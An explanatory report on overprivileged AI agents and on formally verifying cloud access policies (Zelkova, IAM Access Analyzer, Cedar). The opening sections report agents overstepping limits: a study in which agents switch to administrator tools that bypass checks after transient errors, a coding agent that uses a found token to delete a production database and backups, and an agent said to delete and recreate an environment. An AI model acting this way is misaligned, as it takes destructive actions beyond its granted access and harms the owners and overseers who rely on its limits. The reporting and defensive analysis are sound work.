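In one scenario, an agent running the small model Qwen3-4B was asked to enrol a student in a biology course. It called the normal enrolment tool, which returned an error message that the service was briefly unreachable, with an instruction to retry. Instead of retrying or using one of two other ordinary enrolment tools, the agent enrolled the student with an administrator's tool that bypasses all constraints.

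The table gives the share of overprivileged runs for all 11 models. The overall figures are averages of the rates Yang and colleagues report for five types of risk, weighted by the number of scenarios in each. The table also shows three of these types separately: using administrator-level authority, bypassing a validation or approval step, and affecting more people or systems than the user asked for.

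| Model | All scenarios | Administrator authority | Bypassed checks | Wider scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 83.5% | 87.1% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 72.7% | 74.1% | 28.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | 51.8% | 41.4% | 24.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 49.6% | 49.1% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 42.4% | 45.7% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 37.4% | 29.3% | 22.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 27.3% | 19.0% | 18.2% |
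| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 27.3% | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 14.4% | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% | 12.9% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% | 3.6% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The two small models at the top did worst, but size doesn't fully explain the results, since the much larger Qwen3.5-397B also chose a stronger tool in a third of the scenarios. The study dates from June 2026, so the rates may not hold for newer models.

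GPT-5.2 mostly turned to stronger tools after temporary failures. It picked one as its first choice in only five scenarios, but did so in 13 more after trying one weaker tool and in another 35 after trying two. So 48 of its 53 overprivileged runs followed an error that a simple retry would have fixed. The chance of picking a stronger tool probably rose more steeply than these counts, because runs in which the agent retried successfully had already ended.

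Some features of the test may have raised the rates. The standard prompt told the agent that it could try other tools when one failed, and it didn't mention privileges. The researchers also kept words such as "dangerous" and "emergency" out of the tool descriptions, though real descriptions may include them. And some users might not mind if an agent tried a stronger tool after two failures. Still, many real agents work under similar conditions, with vague requests, a mix of tools, and services that sometimes time out.

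### Prompting and training

Ordinary safety training did not fix the problem. Yang and colleagues applied AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests, to two small models. Both became much better at refusing, but one model's overprivileged rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the other's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because the tool test contained only harmless requests, which the models had no reason to refuse.

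The researchers then added a security principle to the prompt, instructing the agent to prefer tools with minimal privileges, avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and retry at the same level before moving up. This lowered the rates, but less so after a lower-privilege tool had failed, which is when the agent most needed the instruction.

Additional training worked better. Three small Qwen models were first trained on 1,994 example runs in which the agent compared the tools' privileges and stuck to the weaker ones. Further training on new requests gave a reward of 1 for finishing the task with weaker tools alone and a penalty of 1 for using a stronger tool too early. For Qwen3-8B, the overprivileged rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. The other two models ended at 39.7% and 18.9%, and the one at 18.9% reasons at length before it acts. Scores on general tests barely changed, and the largest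 drop was about three points, on a test of tool use.

However, the training may have taught something narrower than a preference for low privileges. In both the practice runs and the test, each weaker tool failed once and then worked, so a model could have improved just by learning to retry once. Even the best of the three models still used an unnecessarily strong tool in almost one in five scenarios.

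### Permissions that do not stay idle

An injected instruction can make an agent use permissions that would go unused in an ordinary program. Yang and colleagues show that an agent may also use them without an attacker, just because a service timed out.

This also makes the agent's logs a less reliable guide to what it needs. In the enrolment example, the log would show one failed call to the normal tool and one successful call to the administrator's tool. Someone who removed every tool the agent had not used successfully would wrongly remove the normal tool and keep the administrator's.

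Public reports also describe damage without an attacker. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reviewed more than 7,200 reported incidents and verified 344 cases of damage by agents between September 2023 and May 2026. In 188 of them, an AI system harmed an organization without an outside attacker. Cyera sells products for controlling agents, and a collection of public reports can't show how often agents cause damage. Still, many of the verified cases didn't involve a confused deputy, an agent that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority.

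In one such case, in April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Its task concerned a staging environment, a practice copy kept apart from the live system. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, a credential didn't match, so the agent searched for a way around the problem and found an access token in an unrelated file. It used the token to send a delete command to Railway, which hosted the database. The command also deleted the backups, which were on the same storage volume.

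Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blames the token's undisclosed permissions. In heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, he says that PocketOS created the token only to add and remove web domains, and that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete stored data. Railway's account, by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, puts more weight on missing safeguards. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to those requests, and that PocketOS got its data back.

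Nobody had granted the agent permission to delete the database. It gained that permission by finding the token, much as the agents in the tool study turned to more powerful tools after an error. A reviewer of an agent's access therefore has to check the permissions granted by every credential the agent can read, as well as those in its own policy.

### The AWS disruption

A disruption at AWS in December 2025 led to a public argument about whether to blame an agent or its permissions. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026), unnamed employees told the *Financial Times* that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour outage of one system in parts of mainland China. People familiar with the matter said Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. In the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error,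 not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees also said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions as the operator. The engineer did not need a second person's approval, which would normally be required.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that a misconfigured role was to blame and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It confirmed a brief interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, but denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. In its statement, it didn't say what Kiro did or how long the interruption lasted.

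In both accounts, someone had more access than intended. They differ over how much the agent's behaviour mattered, but they could both be true. A narrower role could have blocked the deletion whether a person or an agent requested it, which supports Amazon's point. But if the employees are right, the excess permission did no damage until an agent chose a drastic way to do its job, and an engineer who could have made the same mistake might not have.

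### What organizations report about their own agents

Polls suggest that agents often do things their owners did not intend, although they rely on respondents' memories and judgement. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 53% of organizations said agents had exceeded their intended permissions and 8% said this never happens. The 445 respondents answered in September and November 2025. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, paid for the poll and helped write the questions. Its chief executive described violations as routine for nine in ten organizations, but he apparently counted everyone who did not answer "never", so the 53% figure is safer to use.

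An agent can exceed its intended permissions without bypassing an access control. In an example from the Cloud Security Alliance, a purchasing agent that is supposed to suggest vendors emails a supplier to ask for a quote. The email system presumably allowed the message, so the agent had the permission, though nobody intended that use. Checking the agent's calls against the same broad policy would not have stopped the email.

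Token Security sponsored the alliance's next poll, *Autonomous but Not Controlled*, which covered 418 professionals in January 2026, according to The Paypers. In it, 65% reported an incident involving an agent in the past year, compared with 47% in the Zenity poll. The samples and sponsors differ, so the gap doesn't establish a rise. The Cloud Security Alliance also found that many agents keep their permissions and credentials after people stop using the agents. It found that when an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of respondents require a person to approve the action and 24% require a log entry, but only 11% block it automatically.

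*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a larger, more recent poll of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. About a quarter had seen an agent connect to a system without approval, and similar proportions had seen one reach data it should not have seen or start an unapproved action. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data, only 49% said they could audit every action an agent takes.

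Most of Zorz's respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But when they named their two main controls, only about a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, making it the least common choice. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that it is hard to say in advance what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt the work that made it useful. Organizations therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but in his experience they rarely do.

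## Proving what a policy allows

Before an organization can restrict a program or an agent, it has to know what the existing policies allow. Engineers can send test requests, but each test covers only one request. Backes and colleagues at Amazon, who described a tool called Zelkova in 2018, report that some AWS customers tried to list every possible request and soon found there were far too many. Others searched the policy's text for warning signs such as wildcards, which misses problems that depend on how statements interact. Zelkova avoids both problems by translating the policy into a logical formula for a solver.

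### From policy to formula

The formula has one variable for each part of a request: $p$ for the principal, $a$ for the action, $r$ for the resource, and others for details such as the network address. For a statement $S$, let $P(S)$, $A(S)$ and $R(S)$ be the principals, actions and resources it lists, and $C(S)$ its conditions. The statement matches a request when this is true:

$$[S] = \Big(\bigvee_{v \in P(S)} p = v\Big) \land \Big(\bigvee_{v \in A(S)} a = v\Big) \land \Big(\bigvee_{v \in R(S)} r = v\Big) \land \bigwedge_{c \in C(S)} c$$

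A request needs to match only one entry in each list, but it must meet every condition. Zelkova then combines the statement formulas using AWS's rule that at least one allow statement must match and no deny statement can match. Any values that make the combined formula true describe a request that the policy allows. Because policies contain text and numbers, Zelkova uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which can handle both as well as true and false values.

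Zelkova turns the wildcard pattern `cs2*/Exam*` into two constraints: the text begins with "cs2" and contains "/Exam". For `ab*bc`, similar constraints would wrongly accept "abc", which begins with "ab" and ends with "bc" but has only one "b", so Zelkova excludes "abc" explicitly. For `a*b*c*d`, requiring a "b" and a "c" somewhere in the middle would allow them in the wrong order. Zelkova translates patterns with more than two asterisks, or with any question mark, into regular expressions, a standard notation that keeps the parts in order.

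Zelkova represents network addresses as strings of 32 bits. The range `11.22.33.0/24` contains every address whose first 24 bits match those of 11.22.33.0. To test whether an address is in the range, Zelkova sets the address's last eight bits to zero and compares the result with 11.22.33.0. A solver can then prove that every address in this range also lies in `11.22.0.0/16`, which fixes only the first 16 bits.

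### Comparing two policies

Zelkova's basic operation compares how permissive two policies are. Policy $X$ is no more permissive than policy $Y$ if $Y$ allows every request that $X$ allows, meaning $X \Rightarrow Y$ is true for all possible values. To check this, the solver looks for a counterexample, a request that satisfies $X \land \neg Y$. If it proves that none exists, the implication is valid.

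Backes and colleagues give the example of a university course that keeps an exam and its answers in a bucket called `cs240`. Policy $X$ lets students read the exam and teaching assistants read both files. Policy $Y$ lets everyone read everything in the bucket, except that it denies students the answers. Every statement concerns the same action, reading a file, so the formulas below omit it:

$$X = (p = \text{students} \land r = \text{exam}) \lor (p = \text{assistants} \land (r = \text{exam} \lor r = \text{answers}))$$

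$$Y = (r \text{ is in the bucket}) \land \neg (p = \text{students} \land r = \text{answers})$$

A counterexample to $X \Rightarrow Y$ would be a request that $X$ allows and $Y$ does not. $X$ covers only files in the bucket, so $Y$'s allow statement matches every request $X$ allows. $Y$'s deny statement matches only students reading the answers, which $X$ never allows. There is no counterexample, so $X$ is no more permissive than $Y$.

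There are many counterexamples in the other direction. $Y$ lets students read any other file in the bucket, such as the class roster. It also lets people outside the university read the answers, because the allow statement covers everyone and the deny statement applies only to students. The person who wrote $Y$ meant to hide the answers from students, but a student could presumably read them too by sending the request without signing in.

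Zelkova checks whether each of two policies allows every request the other allows, so it can report that one is less permissive than the other, more permissive, equivalent or incomparable. The 2018 version did not show the user a counterexample, a feature that Backes and colleagues listed as future work.

A security team can also use the comparison to enforce a rule. Suppose the university wants people to read course files only from its own network. An administrator writes this as a policy with two statements, one allowing reads from that network and the other allowing all other actions from anywhere. Any policy that is no more permissive than this one obeys the rule. Without the second statement, Zelkova would treat permission to upload a file as a violation.

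### A condition that does not restrict access

Zelkova can also catch mistakes that are hard to see in a policy's text. Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a message queue, a service that holds messages until another program collects them. Both let anyone send a message on the condition that it comes from a source called `mytopic`. The only difference is that the second puts the prefix `ForAllValues` before the condition's operator.

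Let $e$ be true if the request names a source, and let $s$ be that source. The two conditions become:

$$\text{first policy: } e \land (s = \text{mytopic}) \qquad \text{second policy: } e \Rightarrow (s = \text{mytopic})$$

The first condition requires a source. The second checks the source only if the request includes one, so anyone can write to the queue by leaving it out.

A text search that flags only unconditional statements open to everyone would miss the second policy, which has a condition. A stricter search that flags every statement open to everyone would catch it, but would also flag the first policy, which is safe. Zelkova classifies both correctly. An engineer could add a special rule for `ForAllValues`, but would have to know about the problem first.

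### Speed and the choice of solver

The problem Zelkova solves is PSPACE-complete because of the wildcards. This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input, and no known method is fast in every case. Real policies are usually much easier. In a test, Zelkova answered 99% of a million random questions in under 160 milliseconds each, including the time to read the policy and build the formula. AWS ran it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day in 2018, and by 2022 was generating a billion solver queries a day.

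Zelkova runs several solvers at once on each question and takes the first answer. The 2018 version used two general solvers, Z3 and CVC4, and an in-house extension called Z3Automata. Backes and colleagues counted which one finished first on two million checks:

| Result of the check | Z3 | CVC4 | Z3Automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| A matching request exists | 959,543 | 39,932 | 525 |
| No such request exists | 965,092 | 34,908 | 0 |

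Z3 and CVC4 would often have run forever on the 525 checks that Z3Automata won. For example, neither could determine whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. The answer is no, because the first pattern only adds a requirement to the second. Z3Automata converts each pattern into a simple machine that reads text one character at a time, which always produces an answer eventually.

People outside Amazon have had similar trouble. In *CloudSec*, Stubbs, Padhy and colleagues (2023) describe an open-source tool that uses the same kind of formula. Z3 hung when they used it to check that a policy allowing paths matching `/sys1*` is no more permissive than one allowing `/*`, but a newer solver, cvc5, proved it. On another small pair of policies, Z3 succeeded and cvc5 hung. They then analysed more than 3,000 policies from a project on Tapis, a research computing platform, and proved that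 only users with one particular role could read or write files in a protected folder. They needed both solvers to find proofs like this one.

### When every solver runs out of time

If no solver finishes within the time limit, Zelkova returns "unknown". This is a problem for S3's Block Public Access feature, which uses Zelkova's results and has to either allow access or block it. According to AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage*, the feature overrides a bucket's own policy.

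AWS treats a timeout as "public". Otherwise, an exposed bucket could pass the check just because its policy was hard to analyse. But a timeout can also lock out legitimate users. If Zelkova has always found a bucket "not public" but can no longer finish the check in time after a solver update, AWS treats the bucket as public and blocks them, although nobody has changed its policy. Some connected devices rely on the same checks, so a timeout could stop the owner of a smart lock from getting into their home.

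AWS faced this risk when it tried to replace CVC4 with its successor, cvc5. In tests with a 30-second limit, cvc5 solved some queries that CVC4 could not, but timed out on others that CVC4 had solved. The developers fixed the fault behind some of these timeouts, but CVC4 was still about twice as fast on many easier queries. AWS added cvc5 and kept CVC4, so it has to maintain both.

### How many addresses count as public

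Block Public Access also needs an exact definition of "public". The original check removed the parts of a policy that were limited to trusted parties, such as a particular AWS account. If the rest still allowed any access, the policy counted as public. This worked poorly for network addresses, because a single company may own millions of them, while a policy that lists enough large ranges can cover most of the internet.

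*Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains that AWS, after talking to customers, decided to treat a policy as public if it allows requests from more than $2^{24}$ (16,777,216) addresses. This limit is the size of the largest address block that one organization typically owns. Zelkova therefore has to count addresses, which SMT solvers are not designed to do.

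In their example, Zelkova first removes a statement that applies only to one account. The remaining statements allow a user called Alice to connect from any address that starts with 14 or 15, allow Bob to connect from any that starts with 20 or 21, and deny everyone at addresses that start with 14. Conditions on usernames don't make these statements trusted, because AWS doesn't assign usernames as it does account numbers. Zelkova sorts the addresses into groups that the policy treats identically, so it needs to test only one address from each:

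| Addresses starting with | Number of addresses | Does the policy allow any request? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16,777,216 | No |
| 15 | 16,777,216 | Yes |
| 20 or 21 | 33,554,432 | Yes |

The allowed groups contain 50,331,648 addresses, so the policy is public. Three tests replace a search through 67 million addresses.

One of the solvers Zelkova now uses cannot combine text with arithmetic, so D'Antoni and colleagues developed a second version that works out in advance which combinations of groups would exceed the limit. In this example, the policy is public if it allows the group starting with 20 or 21, or both of the others. In a test on 700,000 policies with a three-second time limit, the version with arithmetic timed out on 13 policies and the version without it on seven.

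The solver can apply the limit exactly, but where to set the limit is a judgement. A policy passes if it allows 16,777,216 addresses but counts as public if it allows one more.

### Asking who has access

AWS could define "public" once for all its customers, but a customer with a more specific requirement has to write it down, and most never do. To use Zelkova directly, they would need to decide what matters to them, express it as a policy and interpret the result. They would get only a yes or no, with no way to tell whether they had written the requirement correctly.

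In December 2019, AWS launched IAM Access Analyzer, which doesn't need a written requirement. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues explain in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* that the tool determines who has access instead of whether a policy is correct. It produces findings, which are short statements about who can use a resource, and a person decides whether each one is acceptable.

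In their example, access depends on the network a request comes from and the organization that sends it. The policy has three statements:

- Allow requests from network A or network B.
- Allow requests from organization 2.
- Deny requests from network B unless they come from organization 1.

There are a trillion possible AWS account numbers and $2^{128}$ possible addresses in the newer internet format, so listing every request is hopeless. But the policy mentions only two networks and two organizations, and it treats all the others alike. That leaves nine cases:

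| | Organization 1 | Organization 2 | Any other organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network A** | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| **Network B** | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| **Any other network** | Deny | Allow | Deny |

Access Analyzer starts with the broadest possible finding, "anyone from anywhere", and narrows it only when necessary. At each step, it uses Zelkova to check whether the finding includes an allowed request that none of its narrower versions would cover. It could instead report the five allowed cases separately, but real policies have many more conditions, and the list would soon become too long to review.

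For "anyone from anywhere", such a request would have to come from another network and another organization. The policy denies that case, so Access Analyzer tries four narrower findings. "Network A" passes because the policy allows other organizations to use that network. "Organization 2" passes because the policy allows that organization to use other networks. "Network B" and "organization 1" both fail. The only allowed case still missing is organization 1 on network B, which becomes the third finding. The user sees three findings:

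- Requests from network A have access.
- Requests from organization 2 have access.
- Requests from organization 1 on network B have access.

Access Analyzer needed six queries to produce this list. The second finding overstates access, because the policy denies requests from organization 2 on network B. AWS accepts this because an exact finding would need an exception, such as "organization 2, except on network B", and exceptions make findings harder to understand.

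The overstatement cannot hide any access. Let $G(P)$ be the requests that the policy allows and $G(F_i)$ those that finding $F_i$ covers. The algorithm guarantees that

$$G(P) \subseteq G(F_1) \cup \dots \cup G(F_n)$$

If a reviewer is right to accept every finding, the whole policy is safe. Each finding includes at least some access that the policy allows. The drawback is an occasional false alarm, such as a reviewer worrying about organization 2 using network B when the policy doesn't allow it.

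Backes and colleagues tested the method on 165 of the more complicated policies that customers were using. For 64% of them, it produced at most a fifth of the possible findings. For all but one policy, each finding took less than 430 milliseconds on average.

Access Analyzer treats the customer's own account or organization as trusted and reports only access from outside it. Users archive the findings they accept and edit the policy to remove access they don't want. Access Analyzer repeats the analysis whenever a policy changes. Amazon's *Demystify Your Trust Boundary With Interactive Refinement* (2022) calls the result "automatic specification". For example, once a reviewer has accepted findings for three outside parties, the customer in effect has a written requirement that nobody else outside may have access. But if the reviewer archives findings without reading them, the requirement will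 match whatever the policy allowed.

### Combining several policies

Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, but AWS often decides a request by combining several. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows that analysing each policy separately is not enough to determine whether a request is allowed. In the paper's example, a role called Ace in account 111 tries to read a file in a bucket in account 222. Because the accounts differ, both must allow the request. The bucket's policy can name Ace directly, or name account 111 and let that account's administrator decide who gets access.

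| Case | Does Ace's policy allow the request? | Does the bucket's policy name Ace? | Does the bucket's policy name account 111? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | Yes | Deny |
| B | Yes | No | No | Deny |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | Allow |

An analyst who uses Zelkova to check each policy for Ace alone will find, in both case B and case C, that Ace's policy allows the request and the bucket's policy doesn't. But AWS denies the request in case B and allows it in case C, so no rule for combining those two results can be correct in both cases.

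Barnett and colleagues built a tool that checks the bucket's policy twice, once for Ace and once for account 111. Let $I$ be true if Ace's policy allows the request, and let $R(x)$ be true if the bucket's policy allows it for principal $x$. If no policy explicitly denies the request, AWS allows it when

$$I \land (R(\text{Ace}) \lor R(111))$$

The full tool also covers explicit denies, permissions boundaries and organization-wide limits. It returned results for 99% of a million requests within 349 milliseconds. Amazon uses it internally, for example to find everyone who can reach highly sensitive customer data. Doing this with Zelkova required custom code to merge the policies.

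### Whether the guarantees are necessary

In *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a 2022 talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, a UCLA student argued that Zelkova's formal guarantees about access policies are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". The student had helped build a simplified version of Zelkova and still encouraged people to try such tools.

Some of the evidence on overly broad permissions supports this view. A simple text search would have found the action wildcards that account for most of the excess in the PrivLess study. Many organizations could remove a lot of excess access before they needed a solver.

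But a text search can miss public access or report it where there is none. The `ForAllValues` policy looks restricted but is open to everyone. AWS gives the opposite example, a policy that looks public because one statement allows access to everyone, although a second denies it to anyone outside a particular organization. To classify that policy correctly, a tool has to work out how the two statements interact.

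Such mistakes may be tolerable in a report that a person reads, but Block Public Access acts on the results automatically. It analyses millions of policies every day (Bouchet, Cook and colleagues, 2020, *Block Public Access*). A text search that was wrong about one policy in 10,000 would expose or lock 100 buckets for every million policies it checked. A solver usually takes a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to accept those errors. Other security practitioners evidently saw some value in the approach too, as Mohit Gupta and Nick Jones released IAMSpy, an open-source tool based on Zelkova's ideas, at the same conference, according to Datadog Security Labs.

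The talk's other criticism, which is harder to answer, was that a verification is only as strong as its specification and that permissiveness comparisons make broad specifications difficult to write. The university's network rule, for example, works only if the administrator remembers to add a statement that allows every unrelated action. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) likewise treats the check itself as a problem that existing tools, including those for Cedar, already solve, and claims novelty only for what it checks. Access Analyzer makes specification easier for customers who want to know who has access from outside, but customers with other requirements still have to write them down.

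Yeboah-Duako and Datta argue that Zelkova and Access Analyzer are reactive because they report excess access only after deployment. Many Access Analyzer findings do come after deployment, but Block Public Access can reject a public policy before it takes effect. A more basic limitation is that Zelkova analyzes only the policy, so it cannot show whether a program needs the access it has.

### What the proof covers

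Amazon calls this work "provable security" in *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (All Things Distributed, 2019), which says it provides "the highest level of assurance possible" for features such as access policies. Zelkova proves only that the rules have a particular property, and the proof depends on a correct model of the policy language. For the course bucket, it proves that $Y$ allows everything that $X$ allows, but it cannot prove that either policy is what the university wants.

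The model of the language could be wrong, and only comparing it with the real system can show that. Barnett and colleagues generated about 1,500 test cases covering different combinations of policies and used them to compare their model with AWS's real authorization engine and with a program they had written from the public documentation. The model and the engine agreed every time, but the program based on the documentation got two unusual situations wrong. A customer who followed the documentation exactly could have made the same mistakes. AWS has since corrected the documentation.

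Even a much larger verification project needed this kind of testing. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how Amazon spent four years replacing its authorization engine. Its engineers wrote a formal description of what the old engine did, proved 52 properties of it, and proved that the new engine's code followed it. Then they ran both engines on real requests throughout 2023 and found unusual cases that the description had left out. The proofs could not have revealed these omissions, because the new code correctly followed the incomplete description. After eight versions, the engines agreed on $10^{15}$ requests, and Amazon switched to the new one in 2024.

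Outsiders cannot test a model as thoroughly as the cloud provider can. *Model Checking Access Control Policies* (Gouglidis, Kagia and Hu, 2023) verifies example policies for Google Cloud, but its model had to rely on the limited information that Google publishes. Its proofs apply to Google's system only as far as that information is complete and accurate.

The proof also depends on the solver being correct. If the solver finds a request that breaks a rule, software can easily check the answer by putting the values back into the formula. If the solver reports that no such request exists, there are no values to check, so a bug in the solver could hide a request that breaks the rule. AWS wants solvers to produce proofs that a separate program can verify, which was one reason it wanted to adopt cvc5.

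Finally, Zelkova's comparisons concern individual requests. If a policy lets a program read a private file and also write to a bucket that outsiders can read, the program can publish the file by copying it to the bucket, even if each permission is justified. To detect this, an analyst has to follow the information from one request to the next. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026) addresses this problem for policies that govern messages between connected devices, and reports finding no earlier work that verified such flows.

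## Testing policies and narrowing them from evidence of use

A solver can compare two policies over every possible request, but people still have to decide whether the new policy is the one they want. Careful teams test the new policy on sample requests, review the edit, compare the new policy with the old one, and then run it without enforcing it before they let it block anything. Once a policy is in use, they can narrow it by removing permissions that nobody seems to need.

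### Tests for requests that must pass or fail

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine with its own policy language, Rego, and a built-in test runner. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Testing* gives the example of a policy that allows the creation of new users and lets users open their own profiles. A manual page, Open Policy Agent's *opa-test*, contains four tests that fit this policy:

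| Request | Expected decision |
|---|---|
| Create a user | Allow |
| Read the list of users | Deny |
| Bob opens Bob's profile | Allow |
| Alice opens Bob's profile | Deny |

A team needs both kinds of test, because a policy that let every user open every profile would fail only the last of these four.

Each test is a Rego rule whose name starts with `test_`, and a single command runs them all. When a test fails, the report shows the expression that failed and the values of its variables. In an example from Open Policy Agent, a test fails because its author assumed that anyone with write permission could also read, but the policy didn't allow that. Someone then has to decide whether the test or the policy is wrong. The tool also measures coverage, the share of the policy that the tests exercise. Open Policy Agent (2022) lists an option that makes the run fail if coverage falls below a chosen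 percentage.

Coverage shows that the tests reached a rule, but the tests might still pass if the rule were wrong. Mutation testing checks whether they would catch an error by deliberately putting errors into the policy. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) describes a tool that makes many altered copies of a policy, called mutants, each with one error. The tool might turn a permission into a prohibition or the reverse, or replace one role with another. Another kind of mutant targets the default decision, which applies when no rule matches.

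The team then runs its tests on every mutant. If at least one test fails, the tests have "killed" that mutant. According to *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023), a higher share of killed mutants usually means better tests. If a mutant survives, either a test is missing or the error didn't change any decision. When a test is missing, Margrave, a tool described in the survey, can help by generating requests that two policies decide differently, which the developer can add to the tests.

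### An edit that looks stricter

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example of a mistake that tests can easily miss. An online shop's agent has a tool that applies bulk discounts. The policy permits a discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. Someone then edits the "unless" clause so that it applies only if the order also has more than 200 items.

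Adding a condition usually makes a rule stricter. Here, however, the condition is inside an exception, so the exception covers fewer orders and the permission covers more. Suppose the shop has two tests. An ordinary order for 60 items must get the discount, and a limited-edition order for 250 items must not. Both tests pass before and after the edit, although the decision changes for AWS's example of 73 limited-edition items:

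| Order | Original policy | Edited policy |
|---|---|---|
| 60 ordinary items (first test) | Allow | Allow |
| 250 limited-edition items (second test) | Deny | Deny |
| 73 limited-edition items (no test) | Deny | Allow |

The two tests cover every line of the edited rule, because the second triggers both parts of the exception. Mutation testing might not have helped either. If a tool turned the permission into a prohibition, the first test would fail, and if it deleted the exception, the second would fail. The tests would look adequate unless the tool also happened to add a quantity limit to the exception.

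A permissiveness comparison finds the problem without anyone having to think of the right order. Let $q$ be the number of items and $\ell$ be true if the order includes a limited-edition product. The two policies are:

$$\text{old} = (q \ge 50) \land \neg \ell \qquad \text{new} = (q \ge 50) \land \neg(\ell \land q > 200)$$

The solver looks for an order that the new policy allows and the old one does not:

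$$\text{new} \land \neg\,\text{old} = \ell \land (50 \le q \le 200)$$

So the edit opens the discount to every limited-edition order of 50 to 200 items. The new policy also still allows everything the old one did, so AWS's tool, Cedar Analysis, reports that the discount policy has become "more permissive". It reports that the refund policy, which nobody edited, is equivalent to the old one. The tool cannot determine whether the shop wanted this change. But if the edit was supposed to tighten the rule, a reviewer who sees "more permissive" knows to look again and can add the 73-item order as a third test.

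### From review to enforcement

Teams that keep policies in version control can have a colleague review each edit before it takes effect. The reviewer normally sees only the changed lines, which in the discount example seem to tighten the policy, so attaching the result of the comparison helps. AWS also offers a simulator that shows whether a hypothetical request would be allowed, without carrying it out. AWS's *Automated reasoning* describes a check that shows which outsiders could reach a resource if a proposed change took effect.

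Requiring approval for any edit that grants new access would stop the discount edit, but it would miss edits that remove access by mistake. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a photo-sharing application whose policy lets people view their own photos and any public image file. To make the policy easier to read, a developer splits it into three rules: owners may view their photos, anyone may view image files, and nobody may view private files. The new version grants no new access, but because a prohibition overrides every permission in Cedar, owners can no longer view their own private photos.

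The comparison shows that the new version is "less permissive", although the developer meant to change nothing. Making privacy an exception to the rule about image files fixes this and leaves owners unaffected. The tool then proves that the two versions are equivalent. A careful team states in advance which result it expects (equivalent, more permissive or less permissive) and investigates any other result.

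Comparing two policies shows what access the stricter one removes, but not whether anyone relies on it. To find out, a team can run the stricter policy in log-only mode, in which the engine records each decision without enforcing it. AWS's *Policy Overview* describes log-only and enforcing modes for its agent gateway. If the log shows that the new policy would have blocked legitimate requests, the team can correct it before users are affected. The mode seems to apply to a whole policy engine, so switching a live engine to log-only to test one rule would presumably stop it from enforcing the others too. It would be safer to log the new policy's decisions while still enforcing the old policy.

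After the switch to enforcement, the team needs a quick way to go back, such as redeploying the previous version from version control. The tool that Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar (2022) describe in *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning for Generating Interpretable Cloud Security Policies* leaves the existing policies alone and adds a generated policy that must also allow each request. They did this to avoid introducing errors into complicated policies, but it should also make the change easy to undo, since removing the added policy restores the old access. Going back helps only if the new policy was too strict, because restoring the old one will not recover data that has already leaked under a policy that was too loose.

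### Testing the engine

All these checks assume that the engine applies policies correctly. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains how AWS tests this. Engineers wrote Cedar's main components twice, once in Rust as the production code customers use and once as a simple model in Lean, a language that also supports computer-checked proofs. The model has 1,673 lines and the production code has 15,693, partly because the model leaves out the parser and detailed error messages.

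The engineers proved several properties of the model, including that a matching prohibition always blocks a request and that the order of the rules never affects the decision. The hardest proof concerned the validator, a program that checks policies for mistakes before use. The engineers proved that a policy the validator accepts cannot cause a type error, such as a request for an attribute that does not exist. This matters for security because Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error, so a prohibition with a misspelled attribute name would prohibit nothing. While writing the proofs, the engineers found four bugs in the validator, one of which made it run forever on certain inputs.

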